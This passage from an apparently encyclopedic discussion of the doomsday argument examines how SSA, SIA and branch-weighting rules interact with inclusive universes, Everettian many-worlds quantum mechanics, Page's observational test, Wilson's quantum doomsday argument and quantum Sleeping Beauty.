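His objection that Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin change the meaning of their symbols is stronger. In their prior, S means that a randomly selected civilisation is short-lived, but in the probability of your birth rank it means that your own civilisation is. If half of all civilisations have 200 billion people and half have 200 trillion, their formula starts with a probability of one half for S, multiplies the odds by 1,000 and ends at 0.999. But if S is about your own civilisation, the starting value should be 1/1001, the share of people who live in short-lived civilisations, and the result is one half.

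If the choice is instead between all civilisations being short-lived and all being long-lived, Gerig agrees with the original conclusion. Gerig and colleagues later dropped the pool of possible people and simply denied SIA. This change doesn't affect the results in a universe past the limit, because your existence is certain on either approach.

### If every fate exists as well

In Gerig's large universe every possible person exists, but not every possible outcome does, because the Devil is either everywhere or nowhere. Garisto calls a selection inclusive if all the possibilities under consideration are real and you are somewhere among them, and exclusive if only one of them is real. Gerig's choice between a world with the Devil and a world without him is exclusive.

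The doomsday shift disappears if the universe is inclusive, with equally many civilisations that the Devil stops and civilisations that he leaves alone. This is a known mixture again, and SSA, SIA and Gerig's rule all give one half. The shift returns when your existence is guaranteed and you are uncertain about a fate that all civilisations share. The existence of every possible person isn't enough by itself.

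Garisto also denies that a universal doomsday effect can occur without an ordinary one. After you take your early position into account, the expected share of short-lived worlds equals the probability that your own world is short-lived, so neither can change alone. Gerig's result, that the argument fails for one civilisation and succeeds for many, is consistent with this because the two cases are different hypotheses about what exists. Given many civilisations, the expected share of doomed civilisations and the chance that yours is doomed are both 0.99999.

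Garisto tried to use the room number, with SSA, to find out whether all the possibilities are real. On the inclusive hypothesis, civilisations of both kinds exist in equal numbers, so with R at 100,000, only about 1 person in 50,000 is in one of the first ten rooms. On the exclusive hypothesis, only one kind exists and each is equally likely, so the chance of a low room is about one half. Finding yourself in room 7 then seems to favour the exclusive hypothesis by a factor of about 25,000, but that factor depends on the even odds. If you had given the short-lived kind a probability of only 1 in 100,001, its share of the population in the inclusive universe, a low room would be equally likely on both hypotheses, and your room number would give you no reason to prefer either.

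## Parallel branches in quantum mechanics

In Gerig's large universe every possible person exists, but all civilisations share one fate. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, would make every physically possible fate real too. Quantum theory allows an atom to be in a combination of states, such as decayed and not decayed. Everett applied the same equations to detectors and people, so someone who checks the atom also ends up in a combination of having seen it decay and having seen it intact. Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that the person notices nothing odd because the two parts interact with their surroundings and soon stop affecting each other, after which each develops like an ordinary world.

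Each of these parts is a branch, and quantum theory assigns it a number called its amplitude. Its branch weight is the squared size of that number. Under the Born rule, which physicists use to get probabilities from the theory, the weight is the chance of observing what happens in that branch. When a branch splits, its weight divides among the new branches, so the total weight of all branches stays at one.

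Wallace thinks that current quantum mechanics, taken as it stands, leads to parallel branches, though he grants that this is controversial. People who take the idea seriously hold three incompatible views of how it affects the doomsday argument. Some think it cancels the argument, some think it makes the argument absurdly strong, and some think it leaves the argument as it was in one world. They disagree about how you should divide your confidence among the inhabitants of different branches.

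### When the coin lands both ways

Suppose God's coin toss is a quantum event with a weight of one half for each result. Both groups are then real, each in its own branch. Someone in one of rooms 1 to 10 should give heads a probability of one half, just as when God skips the toss and creates both sets of rooms. This holds even under SSA, because the people in the other branch belong in that person's reference class. A single quantum toss therefore has the same effect as the very long series of ordinary tosses described earlier.

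The branches needn't have equal weights. If heads has weight w and each person counts in proportion to the weight of their branch, the low-numbered rooms contribute 10w on heads and 10(1 − w) on tails. The probability of heads for someone in a low-numbered room is then w, the known chance.

Olum uses this to object to the doomsday argument. Its advocates agree that it doesn't apply if both groups exist, so for them the likelihood of a disaster depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. He finds this strange, because the physical processes that might destroy us don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The likelihood also seems to depend on the source of the randomness, as Leslie's answer about the dice did. With a detector of radioactive decay both groups exist, but with a pseudo-random computer program only one seems to, and a follower of SSA who knows of no other observers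 gets 0.990 again.

An Everettian can reduce this last difference. According to Wallace, small quantum differences grow until they affect everyday events, so essentially everything physically possible happens in some branch. If so, in other branches God's program started from a different number and gave a different result. Wallace infers that almost all our uncertainty, except about fundamental physics, is uncertainty about where we are in the branching structure.

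In the earlier example, a single toss settled the fate of every civilisation, and the full doomsday shift returned. If that toss was a quantum event in the early universe, both results exist and the shift disappears. But a law of nature that dooms every civilisation does so in every branch, because all branches obey the same laws. So someone who doesn't know how much weight belongs to branches where humanity lasts is in the same position as someone who doesn't know the long-lived fraction f, and the universal doomsday argument applies unchanged.

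A variant by Eastmond, in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, concerns the moments of one person's life. He supposes that your present moment belongs to many actual futures at once and gives a future with N conscious moments in total a weight of 1/N. The probability of being in moment n is then

$$P(n)=\sum_{N\ge n}\frac{1}{N}\times\frac{1}{N}\approx\frac{1}{n}$$

This is the distribution he would have used for n in complete ignorance, so he concludes that your position gives you no information about how long you will live. His weights don't add up to a finite total, but the cancellation works for any weights, because each history of at least n moments contains moment n exactly once. Learning n therefore leaves the ratios between those histories' weights unchanged. Eastmond also argues that only many worlds can account for consciousness, but the cancellation doesn't depend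 on that claim.

### A test between one history and many

Bostrom and Ćirković accept that the answer depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and think this may be useful. Physicists often say that no ordinary experiment could distinguish many worlds from a theory with a single history, in which the weights are each history's chance of happening. The cosmologist Don Page disagrees. In *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?*, he points out that the two theories can lead us to expect different observations if some branches contain far more observers than others.

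He explains the difference with lottery tickets. In the single-history version, each world gets tickets in proportion to its weight, and one draw decides which world exists. In the many-worlds version, each observer gets tickets in proportion to the weight of their world, so a world with more observers holds more tickets.

Bostrom and Ćirković use two worlds. World A has 10^10 observers and a weight of 1 − 10^-30, which is almost all of it. World B has 10^50 observers and a weight of 10^-30. If there is only one history, the chance that you find yourself in World B is 10^-30, because World B almost certainly doesn't exist. If both worlds exist, the chance is

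$$\frac{10^{50}\times10^{-30}}{10^{10}\times(1-10^{-30})+10^{50}\times10^{-30}}\approx 1-10^{-10}$$

Finding that you live in World B would therefore multiply the odds on many worlds by about 10^30. Finding that you live in World A would multiply the odds on a single history by about 10^10.

Running such a test on the real universe requires a theory that supplies the weights, and there is no accepted one. Page tried a simplified model based on James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's proposal for how the universe began. In this model, if there is only one history, the chance that the universe lasts long enough for observers is about one in 10 to the power of 400 billion. Even if observers exist, the chance that they mostly see the universe expanding is about one in 10 to the power of a billion. If all the histories exist, nearly all observers see it expanding, as we do. Page calls the calculation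 highly speculative, and the many-worlds result relies on a total that diverges, which gives all the probability to infinitely large universes.

The test counts against many worlds in God's Coin Toss. Suppose nobody exists outside the experiment. If there is only one history, your chance of being in one of rooms 1 to 10 is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.505. If both branches are real, it is 10/505, or about 0.020, because most of the weighted population is in high-numbered rooms. So a low room number favours a single history by a factor of about 25. Someone in a low-numbered room who began with even odds between the two versions would become 96% confident of a single history and assign heads a probability of 0.972. Under SSA, the quantum coin therefore removes the doomsday shift only for people who were already very sure that the other branch exists.

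SIA removes both the shift and the test. If you weight each possible history by the number of observers in it, your probability of being in World B is 1 − 10^-10 in the single-history version too. Olum recommends this method for predictions in cosmology. He counts observers in all parts of the quantum state, weighted by the squared amplitudes, and gets the same prediction on either interpretation. He regards SSA's conflicting predictions as a reason to drop it. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that a theory of observers doesn't have to make the two versions empirically indistinguishable. The test can't settle this disagreement, because living in World B would be evidence for many worlds only if SSA were the right rule.

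Page also considers a case where observers exist only in a branch with a weight of 10^-100. Their existence would be astonishing if there were only one history, but the many-worlds version guarantees it. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) addresses the objection that this explanation is too easy, since the theory has only put life in a branch of negligible weight. The paper concedes that branches with some weight aren't all equally explanatory, but replies that its own argument concerns what exists, not which branch we should expect to be in. Page's test does concern which branch we should expect to be in, and in his two-world model it depends on multiplying the weight by the number of observers. An Everettian could instead go by weight alone.

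### If every version of you counts equally

Leslie pointed out in 1996 that if branching multiplies observers, and each observer counts equally whatever the weight of their branch, then you should expect to die very soon, because nearly all the versions of you that ever exist will exist shortly before your death.

Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, first considers a case without branching, in which the total population will be either twice or ten times the number who have lived so far. The probability of being among the people who have lived so far is 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second. He then lets the population grow by branching and counts the people in every branch. The final total is just over twice the number so far if doom comes soon and just over seven times if it comes later, so the probabilities are about 1/2 and 1/7. Being among the people who have lived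 so far therefore favours early doom by a factor of about 3.5.

That factor is small only because the example includes very few splits. Suppose every branch splits in two once a second. After n seconds there are 2^n branches, one more than all the earlier branch-stages combined. The number of branches grows by a factor of 1,024 every ten seconds, so if you split in this way until you died, about 99.9% of all your stages would fall in your last ten seconds. Being alive now would favour death in one second over death in one minute by a factor of about 2^59, or nearly 600 quadrillion. Evidence from mortality tables could not outweigh that. Real branching is far faster, because decoherence, the process that separates branches, takes around 10^-20 seconds.

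Branching also changes the argument's force when it is applied to a single life. Ordinarily, a person's moments are no sparser early in life than later, so an early moment is not surprising in the way that an early place in the rapidly growing human population is. With branching, the number of each person's moments also grows rapidly over time.

Nobody accepts the prediction, so one of the assumptions must be false, and equal counting is an obvious candidate. It runs into a problem even with ordinary laboratory measurements. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) describes a blindfolded experimenter, Hydra, who makes a quantum measurement and splits in two. A principle of indifference seems to require each successor to give each outcome a probability of one half, whatever the weights. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, this contradicts the Born rule, which matches the results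 of experiments.

The number of branches may not be well defined. Wallace says that a description of the world at one scale might contain 100 branches and a finer one 10,000, and that the ratios between branch numbers needn't stay stable as the description gets finer. Wilson acknowledges that most Everettians hold this view but replies that the number, even if indeterminate, is determinately gigantic. His reply supports the direction of the shift, because branches multiply towards the future on any description, but not its size. The size depends on how many more branches there are later than now, and Wallace denies that there is a fact about this.

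Branch counting can be made to agree with the branch weights. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) recounts how Bryce DeWitt argued from branch numbers in 1970, how later critics discredited the approach, and how the philosopher Simon Saunders revived it in 2021 by giving equal probability to branches of equal amplitude. The paper objects that choosing equal amplitudes doesn't follow from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. If the choice is legitimate, though, it also blocks the quantum doomsday argument. If the total weight at any time is divided into pieces of one fixed size, the number of pieces never grows, because splitting only divides weight that was already there.

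### Whether worlds split or were always separate

Wilson considers another response, which changes the picture of branches instead of the counting. On the usual picture, worlds overlap. Two branches that differ today share a single past, so there was only one of you before the split. On the alternative, which Wilson and Saunders prefer for other reasons, worlds diverge. They were separate from the beginning and matched perfectly until the measurement. Nobody splits, so you have as many early stages as late ones.

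The quantum doomsday argument applies only to overlapping worlds, and SIA does not seem to rescue them, because it favours divergence. Suppose there are ten successive two-way splits, with one stage of a person before the first split and one after each split. With overlap there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 stages, or 2,047. With divergence there are 1,024 complete lives of eleven stages each, or 11,264 stages. SIA therefore favours divergence by a factor of about 5.5. The factor is roughly half the number of splits, so with realistic branching it would be enormous within a second. Rejecting SIA removes this bias but leaves defenders of overlap with the quantum doomsday shift, so divergence seems to win either way.

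Wilson distrusts this result, although he believes in divergence. Whether branches overlap or diverge looks like a purely metaphysical question, and a theory of evidence shouldn't be able to answer it so easily. Wallace thinks there may be no fact of the matter, because overlap and divergence could be two descriptions of the same reality. If so, the two descriptions can't justify different expectations about when you will die, and the mistake must be counting every version equally.

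### Confidence that follows branch weight

Wilson's own solution is to use the Born rule to decide how likely you are to be in each branch, and to reason from indifference only about where you are within that branch. He relies on decision-theoretic arguments by David Deutsch, Wallace, Saunders and others that rational people in a branching world should set their credences equal to branch weights. Splitting a branch into a million pieces doesn't change its total weight, so it doesn't change the probability of anything that happens in it. This removes the gigantic shift from branching, whether worlds overlap or diverge.

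The ordinary doomsday argument still applies, because it concerns your position within one branch. In the quantum version of God's Coin Toss, a follower of SSA who reasons in Wilson's way assigns a probability of one half to being in the heads branch. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary toss, where only one group exists, so a low room number raises that probability to 0.990.

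Page's test also fails under the same two-step rule, because the probability of being in World B is 10^-30 whether or not World A also exists. The table shows the result of each way of counting under SSA, assuming there are no observers outside the model.

| How you divide your confidence | Probability of being in World B, if both worlds exist | Probability of heads, given rooms 1 to 10 and a quantum coin | Does further splitting change the answer? |
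|---|---|---|---|
| Every observer counts by branch weight | 1 − 10^-10 | 0.5 | No |
| Every observer counts equally | 1 − 10^-40 | 0.5 | Yes, enormously |
| Branch weight first, then equal counting within the branch | 10^-30 | 0.990 | No |

(The second row treats the model's worlds and the coin's results as single branches that never split again.)

Olum wants the risk of disaster to be the same whether there is one history or many, and achieves this by treating merely possible people like actual ones. Wilson's rule gets the same result by treating the actual people in other branches as if they were merely possible.

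This needs a justification, because on Everett's theory those people are as real as you are, so SSA would normally include them. Wilson bases his on David Lewis's view that possible worlds are all real, and that "actual" refers only to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own place. Wilson proposes that Everett's branches are possible worlds in this sense. Your uncertainty about your branch is then ordinary uncertainty about what the actual world is like. Since the indifference principle already applies only within a single world, he doesn't need a special exception for quantum mechanics.

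The proposal assumes that some derivation of the Born rule works, though critics dispute all of them. Wilson answers that if none works, the many-worlds theory is untenable anyway, so the problem never arises. The proposal also assumes that branches count as alternative possibilities, even though they belong to one quantum state, share a past if worlds overlap, and can in principle interfere with one another. Someone who instead regards branches as distant parts of one reality, like remote regions of an infinite universe, has no reason to leave their inhabitants out of the reference class.

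Wilson also claims that any explanation of why probabilities follow the Born rule would defeat the quantum doomsday argument. This seems right, but the Born rule doesn't by itself lead to the two-step method. In an ordinary experiment, the same number of people see the result in each branch, so weighting each observer by branch weight also gives the Born probabilities. The two methods give different probabilities only when the branches contain different numbers of observers, as in God's Coin Toss or a human extinction. Laboratory evidence for quantum theory therefore can't settle whether many worlds cancels the doomsday argument or makes no difference to it.

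### Sleeping Beauty in a branching world

A dispute over Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails, also concerns the case of unequal numbers. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, the philosopher Peter Lewis (2006) argues that anyone who believes in many worlds must say that she should give heads a probability of one half when she wakes. He begins with a simpler story with no coin, in which Beauty will certainly wake on both Monday and Tuesday. He compares her with someone who makes a quantum measurement with two equally weighted results. Beauty and the measurer each have two successors who remember the original person but not each other, and each successor can be unsure which one she is.

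Before the measurement, the Everettian observer must give each result a probability of one half, because otherwise the theory loses the Born rule and therefore all its predictions. Lewis infers that on Sunday Beauty should likewise treat her two wakings as if only one would happen, with a chance of one half for each. In the full story, tails is then in effect followed by a second coin toss between Monday and Tuesday. Beauty expects to wake exactly once however the first coin lands, so waking is no evidence for tails.

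Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *A thirder and an Everettian*, reply that the likeness is superficial. A quantum measurement produces two branches, each with one result. If Beauty's coin lands tails, the Monday and Tuesday wakings are both certain to happen, and they lie on the same branch. Everettians have a reason to give fractional probabilities only to futures that branch, so they can answer one third like anybody else. Papineau and Durà-Vilà allow that the physicist Lev Vaidman's account might support Lewis. On that account, an observer can be ignorant of which branch she is on after the split, and her earlier self should adopt the same probabilities as she does then. This reasoning might seem to carry over to Beauty on Sunday. Papineau and Durà-Vilà say that if it does, that counts against Vaidman's account.

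Their objection seems correct. Lewis's inference requires uncertainty about which day it is to work like uncertainty about which branch you are on. The Born rule gives no reason to think it does, because the two wakings on tails have the same weight and neither reduces the other's. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* had already argued for one third by comparing a single week of the experiment with many weeks that Beauty can't tell apart.

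The calculation is simplest in the version by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll. They derive the Born rule from the principle that your probability for an outcome should depend only on the state of you and the detector, not on what happens elsewhere. A blog post by Carroll, Preposterous Universe's *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), gives the resulting formula:

$$P(O_i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

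Here w_i is the branch weight of observer O_i, and the sum runs over everyone you might be, including several observers on one branch or one person at several times. If Beauty's coin is a quantum event, her three possible wakings each have a weight of one half. Dividing each weight by their total of 3/2 gives heads a probability of one third. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) contrasts this with a three-branch case, in which tails leads to a second quantum measurement that decides between Monday and Tuesday. The wakings then have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the probability of heads is one half. Lewis wanted to reduce the original story to this double toss.

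God's Coin Toss with a quantum coin has the same structure as the two-branch case. The formula gives the same answers as SIA for an ordinary toss, including a probability of one half for each outcome once you learn that your room number is low. So Sebens and Carroll's principle supports the cancellation, and anyone who prefers Wilson's method has to deny that each of several observers on one branch should receive that branch's full weight.

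Wilson's method doesn't by itself require SSA, either. If branches are like ordinary possibilities, a person still has to decide whether possibilities with more observers deserve more confidence, which is what followers of SSA and SIA disagree about for a single ordinary toss. With SIA, the answer for the quantum coin is again one half. Wilson defends one third for Sleeping Beauty, which is SIA's answer.

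Darren Bradley thinks this answer has a serious drawback. His *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* defends one half and argues that people who answer one third can't avoid confirming the many-worlds theory too easily. If waking favours tails because tails produces more wakings, then existing seems to favour the many-worlds theory, even before anyone has done an experiment, because that theory implies more observers. Wilson makes the same complaint about SIA, although he denies that Beauty's case and the quantum case are analogous.

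Whether the theory gets this free support depends again on how observers are counted. In the model with Worlds A and B, the expected number of observers in a single history is about 10^20, nearly all of it from the tiny chance of World B. If both worlds exist and each observer counts fully, the total is about 10^50, so SIA favours many worlds by a factor of 10^30. But if each observer counts by branch weight, the total is again about 10^20, and SIA favours neither theory. A follower of SIA can therefore avoid Bradley's conclusion if she accepts that an observer in a branch of weight 10^-30 counts only 10^-30 as much as an observer in a theory with one history. Page accepts this and describes weights as measures of how much each history exists. Many people find it hard to see how anyone could exist to a lesser degree.

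### Whether you can be unsure which branch you are on

All these calculations assume that a person can already be on one branch or another without knowing which. In *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that this makes sense. Sebens and Carroll say that after a detector has registered a result, but before the observer has looked, there are two copies of her, one on each branch. But the same quantum state can be written with her state appearing only once, multiplying everything else. Kent sees no reason to say that there are two copies rather than one person who hasn't yet interacted with the detector and has nothing to be uncertain about.

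He also asks when the copying would occur. If every observer splits the instant a distant measurement finishes, the theory needs a preferred standard of simultaneity, which conflicts with relativity. If the splitting spreads outwards at the speed of light, some unexplained influence has to carry it. If observers were separate from birth, each copy must already have had its own future results. And if branches are only a convenient way of dividing up the quantum state, as most Everettians now say, there is no objective fact about which branch you are on, so you can't be ignorant of it.

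If worlds diverged, some of these questions would have answers, because the copies would always have been distinct. If worlds overlap instead, Kent's doubt applies directly to forecasts of extinction. The events that will decide humanity's fate mostly haven't happened yet, so we are on the part that the doomed and lasting branches share. Counting by weight still works. The early people exist once, with a weight of one, and the later people exist with weight f, the weight of the branches where humanity lasts. An early person has successors on both kinds of branch, in proportions f and 1 − f, and there is no further fact about her own future that she could learn from her birth rank. This resembles the situation in which Leslie conceded that the doomsday argument works less smoothly, except that Everett's theory is fully deterministic.

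Kent would not rely on such a picture. He argues that even if someone found a natural rule that defined the branches objectively, it would be simpler to suppose that only one branch is real, chosen at random according to the Born weights. God's quantum coin would then land only one way, and the occupants of rooms 1 to 10 would again have to choose between SSA and SIA.
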